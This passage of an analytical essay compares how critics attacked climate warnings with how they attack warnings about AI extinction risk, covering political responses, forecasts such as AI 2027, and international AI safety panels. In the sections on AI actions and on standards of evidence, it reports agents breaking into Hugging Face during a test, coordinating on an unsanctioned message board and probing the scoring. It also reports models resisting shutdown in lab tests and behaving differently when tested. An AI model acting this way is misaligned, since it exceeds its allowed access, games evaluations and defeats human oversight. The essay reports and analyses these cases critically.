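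Some scientists who objected to exaggeration still supported climate protests. In April 2019 Mann and Katharine Hayhoe, another prominent climate scientist, were among 22 lead authors of a letter to *Science* supporting young protesters. More than 3,000 other experts signed it. The letter said the protesters' concerns were justified and supported by the best available science. Mann separately criticised exaggerated claims of doom.

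### The argument over doomism

Mann and others use "doomism" to mean the belief that catastrophe is now unavoidable and action is therefore pointless. Doomists turn a conditional warning into an unconditional prediction, which is the error Crichton attributed to environmentalists in general. Mann says opponents of climate policy have exploited doomism, because people who think it is too late have as little reason to cut emissions as people who think there is no problem.

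Despair is common. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed. But the survey could not show that exaggerated articles had caused this belief, or that those who held it did less about climate change. McIntosh reports that a Swedish climate modeller told him about distraught teenagers, which is a good reason for concern but only an anecdote.

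An activist friend of McIntosh's defended Bendell by arguing that people may need to break down before they can accept how much must change. McIntosh replied that a case that needs exaggeration is either invalid or dishonest, and that exaggeration provokes a backlash. His first point doesn't depend on how people respond, which neither he nor his friend had much evidence about.

The label can also be unfair to scientists who are merely pessimistic. In 2024 The Guardian surveyed 380 senior IPCC authors and editors, and 77 percent expected at least 2.5 °C of warming. A scientist who expects this much warming should be free to say so, because expecting governments to fail is different from claiming that they cannot succeed.

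### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

On 28 October 2025, shortly before a UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo criticising a "doomsday view" in which climate change destroys civilisation within decades. Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, had invested heavily in clean energy and written a book called *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*. In the memo, he wrote that warming would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He wanted governments to judge their progress by human welfare more than by temperature, and to spend more on health and farming.

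Climate scientists mostly objected to Gates's framing. Few had predicted human extinction, so Gates seemed to be refuting a view his intended readers did not hold. Mann said Gates had things backwards because climate change was itself the greatest threat to developing countries. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton accused Gates of setting climate spending against aid to the poor, a choice he associated with climate sceptics. Oppenheimer also expected opponents of climate action to misuse Gates's words.

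President Trump announced almost at once that he had won the "War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Bill Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates had not admitted this, and he called Trump's claim a misreading.

The scientists were right about the misuse, but that does not make Gates's central claim false. Mann had been attacking doomism for eight years, and the IPCC does not forecast the end of humanity. The better objections were about the claim's implications. A danger far short of extinction can still deserve large spending, and warming worsens many of the health and farming problems that Gates cares about.

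### How critics used the corrections

Critics of climate science have often quoted its defenders' complaints about tone. *Global Warming Hysteria*, a post on the website of the conservative religious magazine First Things, presented Feinberg and Willer's experiments as an admission by scientists that "hysteria" undermined belief in warming. In a 2019 *Forbes* article, Michael Shellenberger, an environmental writer who thinks activists exaggerate climate change, quoted Caldeira and other scientists to argue against apocalyptic claims.

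Climate scientists would have given critics better material by staying quiet. In October 2019 the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil asked Zion Lights, a spokeswoman for Extinction Rebellion, for the scientific basis of its claim that billions would die. She conceded that scientists disputed the claim and could not defend the number. Neil did not need help from Mann or Caldeira to ask that question, and he could have asked climate scientists the same thing if they had endorsed the figure or avoided discussing it.

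These cases are all anecdotal. Nobody measured trust in climate scientists immediately before and after Mann criticised Wallace-Wells, or separated the effect of Gates's memo from that of other news. The memo gave Trump something new to quote but did not change his opinion, since he had called climate change a hoax for years.

The closest experiments concern protest tactics. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a movement's moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics. Moderates may therefore benefit from a visible contrast with extremists. But the experiments did not test false claims or a scientist's public correction of them. Researchers could easily test the effect of such a correction by showing people an exaggerated forecast, giving half of them a correction from an allied scientist, and then asking everyone how much they trusted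 climate scientists.

Until someone does this, the strongest argument for correcting allies is that it keeps false numbers from spreading. The form of the correction probably matters too. Mann and Schmidt named the author and the error, so a critic who quoted them fairly could only repeat a narrow point about methane or satellites. Gates rejected a general outlook without naming anyone, which let Trump apply the rebuke to the whole field.

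## How the charge is made against warnings about advanced AI

President Trump had called climate change a hoax for years. On September 14, 2026, he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax too. He later suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions of the warning he rejected. In one, people misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen. In the other, which gets more attention, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Engineers find it hard to specify a goal exactly, and a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist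 being switched off, and if it were far more capable than people, it might succeed.

### Trump's hoax posts

Trump did not say in his posts which step of that argument was wrong. In one, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities". In an essay published two days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had worried instead about a swarm of software agents taking over the internet.

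Trump asked one good question, which was when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Amodei had just called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. One answer is that CFC makers supported international limits in 1986, when they expected to have substitutes and wanted their foreign rivals to face the same rules. Companies may ask for rules when they expect to survive them, so such a request is only modest evidence of sincerity, and it is not evidence of a conspiracy.

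Trump's allies made the claim about motive more directly. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Basu reports no letters or payments that could support that claim.

The president's tone soon softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he said the risks could be managed and that he was open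 to guardrails.

Trump's policy changed less than his tone. The main difference is that he now admits there is a risk to manage. Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, reported that on 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, Trump was not against some guardrails. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

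### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made an early and careful version of the religious comparison in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*. He wrote about hopes for AI rather than fears of it, focusing on popular books in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had promised that people would copy their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise. Geraci found that these promises followed the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a new world replaces an unsatisfactory one and people receive new bodies to enjoy it in.

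In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to warnings. Thelot divides the millenarian story into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, job losses are the tribulation, and the researcher who makes the machine safe is the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

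The six stages of the scheme combine the beliefs of people who disagree. The prophecy and the utopia come from enthusiasts, and the catastrophe comes from pessimists. Thelot also cites scientists diverting an approaching asteroid as a secular example of the pattern. A correct asteroid warning would fit the pattern too, so fitting it can't show that a warning is false.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the best-known accusation in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult with all the hallmarks of millenarianism. He copied Wikipedia's definition of the term and inserted AI equivalents in brackets. He gave "AI bans" as the equivalent of the new, purified world that follows disaster in the definition. But a ban would mostly keep the world as it is rather than create a new one. His own essay fits the definition better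 in places, since he promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" and describes a possible "material utopia".

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs replied in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen had promised to consider the argument on its merits and then called its supporters names. Jacobs wrote that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill us all.

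Some of Andreessen's points were better. He linked to a former researcher's unhappy account of working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group in Berkeley. Accounts like that are a fair reason to be cautious about a close-knit group's judgement, though they have no bearing on arguments that outsiders can check. He also asked what would falsify the theory and how anyone would know the danger was getting near. Anyone who warns about AI should answer those questions.

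His argument that AI cannot threaten people because it is not alive and has no goals is much weaker. A chess program is not alive, but it reliably makes moves that lead to checkmate. The warning depends only on a system being good at reaching some result, whether or not it has feelings about the result.

### Ideology and failed catastrophes

Other critics think the warnings serve an ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to a technological transformation of humanity, and the last two have supplied much of the money and many of the people for work on AI risk.

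In a paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the people behind this drive use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for harm they are already doing. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, makes the charge against chief executives who promise that utopia will arrive "any day now".

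The history may explain why some people took up the subject, but it does not show whether a powerful AI system would be safe. The two critics also want researchers to stop trying to build one system that can do everything, and to build systems for defined tasks instead, with safety protocols for each. Many of the people they criticise would welcome that change.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One reason it may not be is that it groups together people who oppose each other. For example, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who draw on the TESCREAL paper, write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped move the AI extinction agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen had called that agenda a cult.

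In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, whereas they should differ mainly over values if ideology explained the dispute. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present AI can do, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

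The study can't rule out hidden motives, because it covers only what guests of one podcast chose to say. The researchers also had to infer more than two-fifths of the value judgements because the speakers left them unstated. Still, the study suggests that new evidence could settle some of the dispute.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the center's James Lewis treats fear of AI as one more panic in a long line, and says that every earlier one turned out to be mistaken. His list includes famine, overpopulation, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse, but leaves out ozone loss.

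One of his examples counts against him. He mocks a pundit's 2019 forecast that a new pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that figure includes only the deaths that governments recorded as Covid. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overestimated the deaths, but the pandemic began within a year of the forecast.

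Lewis's essay is more useful on policy. He argues that exaggerated fear could produce rules that slow economic growth and hurt poor people most. That is a real harm a false alarm could do, and people who warn about AI should take it into account. But he assumes from the start that the warning is false, writing that the question is not whether the warners are right, "since they are not".

The academic literature gives critics better support than Lewis does. Bareis and his co-authors reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little to back them up. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious, and one stipulated that it would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". The criticism of those papers is fair. However, Bareis and his co-authors searched two journal databases in September 2024, so they missed everything AI agents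 have done since and much of the technical research, which often appears outside journals.

### Doom as advertising

Critics now commonly accuse AI companies of predicting doom to advertise the power of their products. When a company says that its next model might be dangerous, it is also saying that the model will be very capable. The earlier scientists seldom faced this accusation. Rowland and Sagan did not sell the CFCs and nuclear weapons they warned about, and DuPont, which sold CFCs, said they were harmless.

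Andreessen quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Lewis thinks companies have learned that talk of apocalypse attracts attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that such talk encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. Andreessen adds that established companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. He calls them "Bootleggers", after the smugglers who profited when America banned alcohol. Trump says that regulation would ruin the companies, so he and Andreessen can't both be right about the same rules.

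The best evidence for the charge is the gap between what some executives said and did. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By July he had launched his own AI company. Altman signed a warning about extinction in May 2023. The next year his company, OpenAI, opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for serious harm. The group behind the warning had helped draft the bill. An executive might sincerely fear AI and still build it, believing that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. That explanation is convenient, though, and outsiders can't easily test it.

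There is less evidence that warnings of doom bring in money. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while the warnings were spreading. Swoboda's team found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. Their simpler explanation was that ChatGPT's success attracted both investors and people worried about AI. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, so a sceptic might want someone else to check the finding. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, stocks slipped on the prospect that companies would build fewer data centres. Suppliers of chips and building materials had the most to lose, so the fall shows only that a warning can cost the industry money, not how it affected Anthropic.

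People also have financial reasons to play down the danger. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarmism, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Strict rules would hurt Andreessen's investments.

The resignations of 2026 are the best evidence against the charge. *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

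Coxon and Robinson gave up their jobs to criticise their employers. They may have gained attention by leaving, but they could have kept their salaries by staying quiet. Their departures make it hard to believe that the fear of AI is only a marketing device, though a company could still exploit fears that its staff sincerely hold. Two resignations are also weak evidence of what most employees think. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture could be correct even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

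### One sentence and a percentage

The most widely quoted answer to the charge that only cranks worry about extinction is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The Center called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, as did Amodei and Altman. Many signatories were academics with no AI company to promote. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

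The sentence is so short that people who agree on little else could sign it. Unlike the letter calling for a pause, it proposes no particular policy, so critics could not dismiss it as a campaign for one. But it gives no mechanism, date or probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it beside someone who put it at 50 percent. The signatures showed that eminent researchers took the danger seriously, which answered the charge that only cranks did, but the sentence gave readers no reason to think the researchers were right.

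Some researchers have since estimated the risk numerically. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the same newsletter. His estimate is more informative than Ehrlich's phrase about nuclear winter, "cannot be excluded", and he was careful to separate present models from future ones. But it is a personal judgement, whereas a climate scientist would derive a forecast of warming from a tested model.

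Events can hardly test such a number either. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent and Hubinger puts it at 10 percent. If humanity survives the decade, which is the only result anyone could record, the odds that Hubinger's figure was the better one should change by a factor of

0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90

A listener who started with no preference between the two figures would still give Hubinger's a 47 percent chance of being the better one. Researchers who want people to believe such estimates therefore need to show their reasoning and name earlier events that would raise or lower the estimates.

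### Pointing to what AI has done

Warnings about AI now rely more on what existing systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

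The attack partly answers Andreessen's question about how anyone would recognise the danger zone. It showed that agents could coordinate and break rules to pursue a goal nobody had meant to give them, which is one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. It does not show that they could defeat a determined effort to stop them, or that they would try to harm anyone. Amodei cited the attack when he warned that a similar swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast that is much less well established than the attack itself.

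It also made poor advertising. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Large effects without superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake the world and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive mostly at the speed at which people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results can be checked and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

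Like Thompson and Schneider on nuclear winter, they drop the most extreme outcome but still see a serious danger. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or a rogue AI system, so people who disagree about extinction could support much of the same work.

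The argument's weak point is its assumption about speed. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. If the worst harms come from inside AI companies, slow adoption elsewhere will give less protection. The three researchers may still be right that superintelligence is unlikely. Their argument also shows that people can take AI very seriously without expecting the end of the world.

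### What the public and the experts believe

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, although a Republican president had called the danger a hoax three weeks earlier. Our World in Data reports that 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

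These polls do not measure trust in the people giving the warnings. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork, and someone who fears extinction may have got the idea from a film. The Quinnipiac figure combines respondents who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned. Neither result shows whether Coxon's resignation or Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, and no poll of the public can show whether the danger is real.

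In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 percent. Only about 15 percent of the researchers they contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2026, which could have changed opinions either way.

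The experts were also more hopeful than the public. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can expect AI to do a lot of good and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster. However, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, 38 to 51 percent of researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more.

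## Deciding which strategies carry over to advanced AI

The strategies that helped the earlier scientists depended on conditions that AI may not meet. Rowland could answer the claim about volcanoes with ozone measurements going back to 1956, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction from AI. The table lists each strategy's condition and whether AI meets it.

| Strategy | What it depended on | Does AI meet the condition? |
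|---|---|---|
| State a high standard of evidence | An agreed chain of causes that outsiders could check | For today's systems, but not for extinction |
| Publish before seeking publicity | Specialists elsewhere who could repeat the work | Only if companies give them access |
| Correct errors in public | Claims specific enough to be wrong | For forecasts of capability, but hardly for extinction |
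| Answer attacks on motive | Evidence from people with nothing to gain | Partly |
| Hand the claim to a panel | Plenty of research, and years to review it | There is research, but perhaps not enough time |
| Choose a tone that moves people | Something the audience could do | Seldom, for ordinary people |

### A standard of evidence without an agreed model

Sagan's rule that apocalyptic claims need better evidence than other claims was useful because critics could apply it one step at a time. Levi and Rothman doubted the TTAPS team's smoke figures, but both teams multiplied the same four factors. People who disagree about AI share no such formula. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

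Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off one that misbehaves. Others saw AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29 on whether people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, where 1 means strongly disagree and 5 means strongly agree.

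The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, or knew only the name. Sceptics might worry more if they read more, but people who find a danger implausible have less reason to study it. The averages are rough because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the few safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

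Even without an agreed model, someone warning about AI can apply Sagan's rule to each step separately. The evidence about present systems is fairly good. In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Other researchers can repeat such tests and change the set-up to see what affects the result.

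Drawing conclusions about future systems from those tests is much harder. The panel noted that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not last outside it. Bad behaviour may also disappear outside the test if an artificial set-up produced it. The International AI Safety Report, a second major assessment, calls this general problem an "evaluation gap", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

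Extrapolating a trend is not enough to establish that advanced AI would be dangerous. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, a four-month doubling time makes the tasks 64 times as long, while a seven-month doubling time makes them about 11 times as long. Hansen's figure of 5 metres of sea-level rise also depended on the assumed doubling time. Even a correct forecast of coding ability would not show that a system would act against people, or that it would succeed.

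*Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects that the one-sentence statement on extinction compares AI to the wrong nuclear danger. It argues that AI is less like the sudden destruction of a nuclear war than like a nuclear winter, in which uncertain disruptions spread through global systems. The evidence for the two dangers is also similar, because researchers can test some of the steps in each but cannot safely test the whole sequence.

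### Publishing first when outsiders cannot repeat the work

Rowland and Molina's paper gave other chemists what they needed to check the theory in their own laboratories, but a paper about an unreleased AI model gives outsiders much less to check its claims with. According to the UN panel, companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

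For AI, the useful equivalent of publishing first is letting an outside team examine the model before announcing the danger. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is more persuasive than OpenAI's account alone would have been, because METR did not build the agents.

Waiting for such a check usually does little harm, even in a fast-moving field. Sagan went public 54 days before his paper appeared. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 36 percent in 54 days. That is rapid growth for an industry, but a delay that long would seldom make a warning useless. The exceptions are dangers already under way, such as an attack in progress. For these, NASA's Arctic warning is a better model, though the warning should also state the probability of harm, which NASA left out.

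### Scoring "AI 2027"

Rowland could correct his mistake about chlorine nitrate because he had given a number. Some people who warn about AI have also made predictions that are easy to check. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario "AI 2027" with Eli Lifland and others. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

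The group has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding test would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group also admitted that it had drawn one graph wrongly. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 66 percent as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104 percent as fast as a typical run of the group's model that reached the same milestone on time.

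Other ways of averaging the results would have given 75 or 84 percent, so the group did not choose the most flattering number. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90 percent, but it had also dropped some old predictions, including the failed one about the coding test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The group called its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion its biggest error, then wondered whether it had picked a bad measure. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened.

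The lead authors have also published how their forecasts changed. The table shows the year by which each thought there was an even chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row is based on the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

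| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Unlike Crichton's man with the placard, who only ever postpones his date, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. They gave reasons each time, as honest forecasters should. But Lifland's date moved by 29 years between 2021 and 2025, so anyone planning around one of these dates should expect it to change again.

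The forecasters complain that newspapers misreported them. The Guardian, for example, ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Reporters had compared the year the group once thought most likely with a later estimate of the median, the date by which the total chance reaches 50 percent. The two can be years apart. If the chance that an event happens is 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and 7 percent in 2031, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2031.

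The complaint is fair, but the group invited the mistake by putting 2027 in the title. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group stated its uncertainty in the text and later added a paragraph about it to the foreword, but many more people have seen the title than have read the text.

A detailed story can also sound more likely than it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the AI 2027 scenario follows what its authors thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then fills in details they knew were unlikely, such as its exact goals. If a story has ten independent details, each 70 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is less than 3 percent.

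Since mid-2026 the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense, because if a government slowed AI down, that would not prove the forecasters wrong about the technology. But the assumption also gives them an excuse if their predicted date passes. They could limit this excuse by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown.

Companies make dated forecasts too, often with less detail. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher restated this as a testable claim and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted it to predict intermediate steps too. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet can be checked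 between March and September 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have scored predictions from "AI 2027" on measures such as revenue and coding scores, which show how fast AI is improving. Even if all of these predictions were correct, they would barely test the scenario's most important claim, that a superhuman system would kill people.

### Warnings from the companies that build AI

Rowland could answer suspicion about his motives by showing his data, but some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that control the data. A commentary in Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". It suggested one possible reason: warning of a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

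Disclosing an interest is therefore not enough when everyone already knows about it. A company can do more by releasing results that outsiders can check and by supporting rules that would cost it money. Independent researchers can help by repeating the company's tests. Employees who resign in protest may be unable to publish the evidence that alarmed them, so they too need someone outside the company to confirm it.

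### Two panels for AI

Two bodies now do for AI something like what the IPCC does for climate research.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 |
| Who writes it | More than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts under Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
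| What governments do | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each name an adviser | The Assembly appoints the members for three years |
| Who controls the text | The experts | The panel |
| Latest output | Second full report, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; full report due in 2027 |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), from the older project, makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes. Under its mandate, the UN panel must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and must exclude military uses of AI.

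Unlike the IPCC, neither body needs governments to approve its text line by line. This protects its reports from the kind of cuts diplomats made in Berlin in 2014, but it also makes the findings easier for governments to disown. The United States may well do so. It and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN panel when the General Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American agencies helped sponsor the ozone assessment, but the two Americans on the UN's AI panel sit only in a personal capacity.

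The two bodies are also not independent sources, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report when it describes its central problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act on it.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets out procedures under which its authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition does this partly by listing possibilities. Computer Weekly quotes it as saying that progress could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically. This is a fair statement of uncertainty, but no outcome could contradict it, and a minister cannot plan with it unless the authors also say how likely each possibility is.

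The UN panel also has to document disagreements, but it presented its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complains that this obscures the disputes that a panel of 40 experts ought to reveal. The paper recommends that the panel use calibrated language and publish how it handles minority views.

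The criticism is largely right. The panel did give conflicting forecasts for the economy, from a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But it wrote that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems" without giving a probability or a level of confidence. It gave jobs, biological weapons and energy use as examples of questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, but left out the question experts dispute most sharply, which is whether people could lose control of AI.

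Tucker and colleagues also wanted to know more about the UN panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts and published no declarations of interest by its members. The critics set a good example by disclosing that Dignum had served on the UN body that first recommended the panel. Their publisher disclosed that it too had taken money from Omidyar.

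They also noted that the panel relied heavily on test scores from developers and groups close to them, although it had warned that developers control much of the testing. A panel cannot avoid this when few others have access, but it could at least mark which findings outsiders have reproduced.

Time is the harder problem. Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's paper and the Montreal Protocol. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that an AI company could do without human programmers by mid-2028. The UN panel would have published only one or two full reports by then. Lifland's date for the same milestone was mid-2030, which would allow time for only a couple more.

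The panel wrote its preliminary report on AI in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. It left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, and the report received far less review than an IPCC report does. The UN published it on 1 July, so even this quickly written report does not cover the Hugging Face attack later that month.

A yearly report is therefore too slow to be the only product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed reports every six months and special reports on timely topics. The UN panel plans to issue briefs between its annual reports. The Ozone Trends Panel influenced DuPont by answering one narrow question well, which suggests that each brief should do the same. A brief could examine whether agents in a particular incident had coordinated against their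 instructions, and leave the chance of extinction to the annual report.

### Tone and the charge of distraction

Frightening messages work best when people can do something effective about the danger, but a household cannot do much about a data centre.

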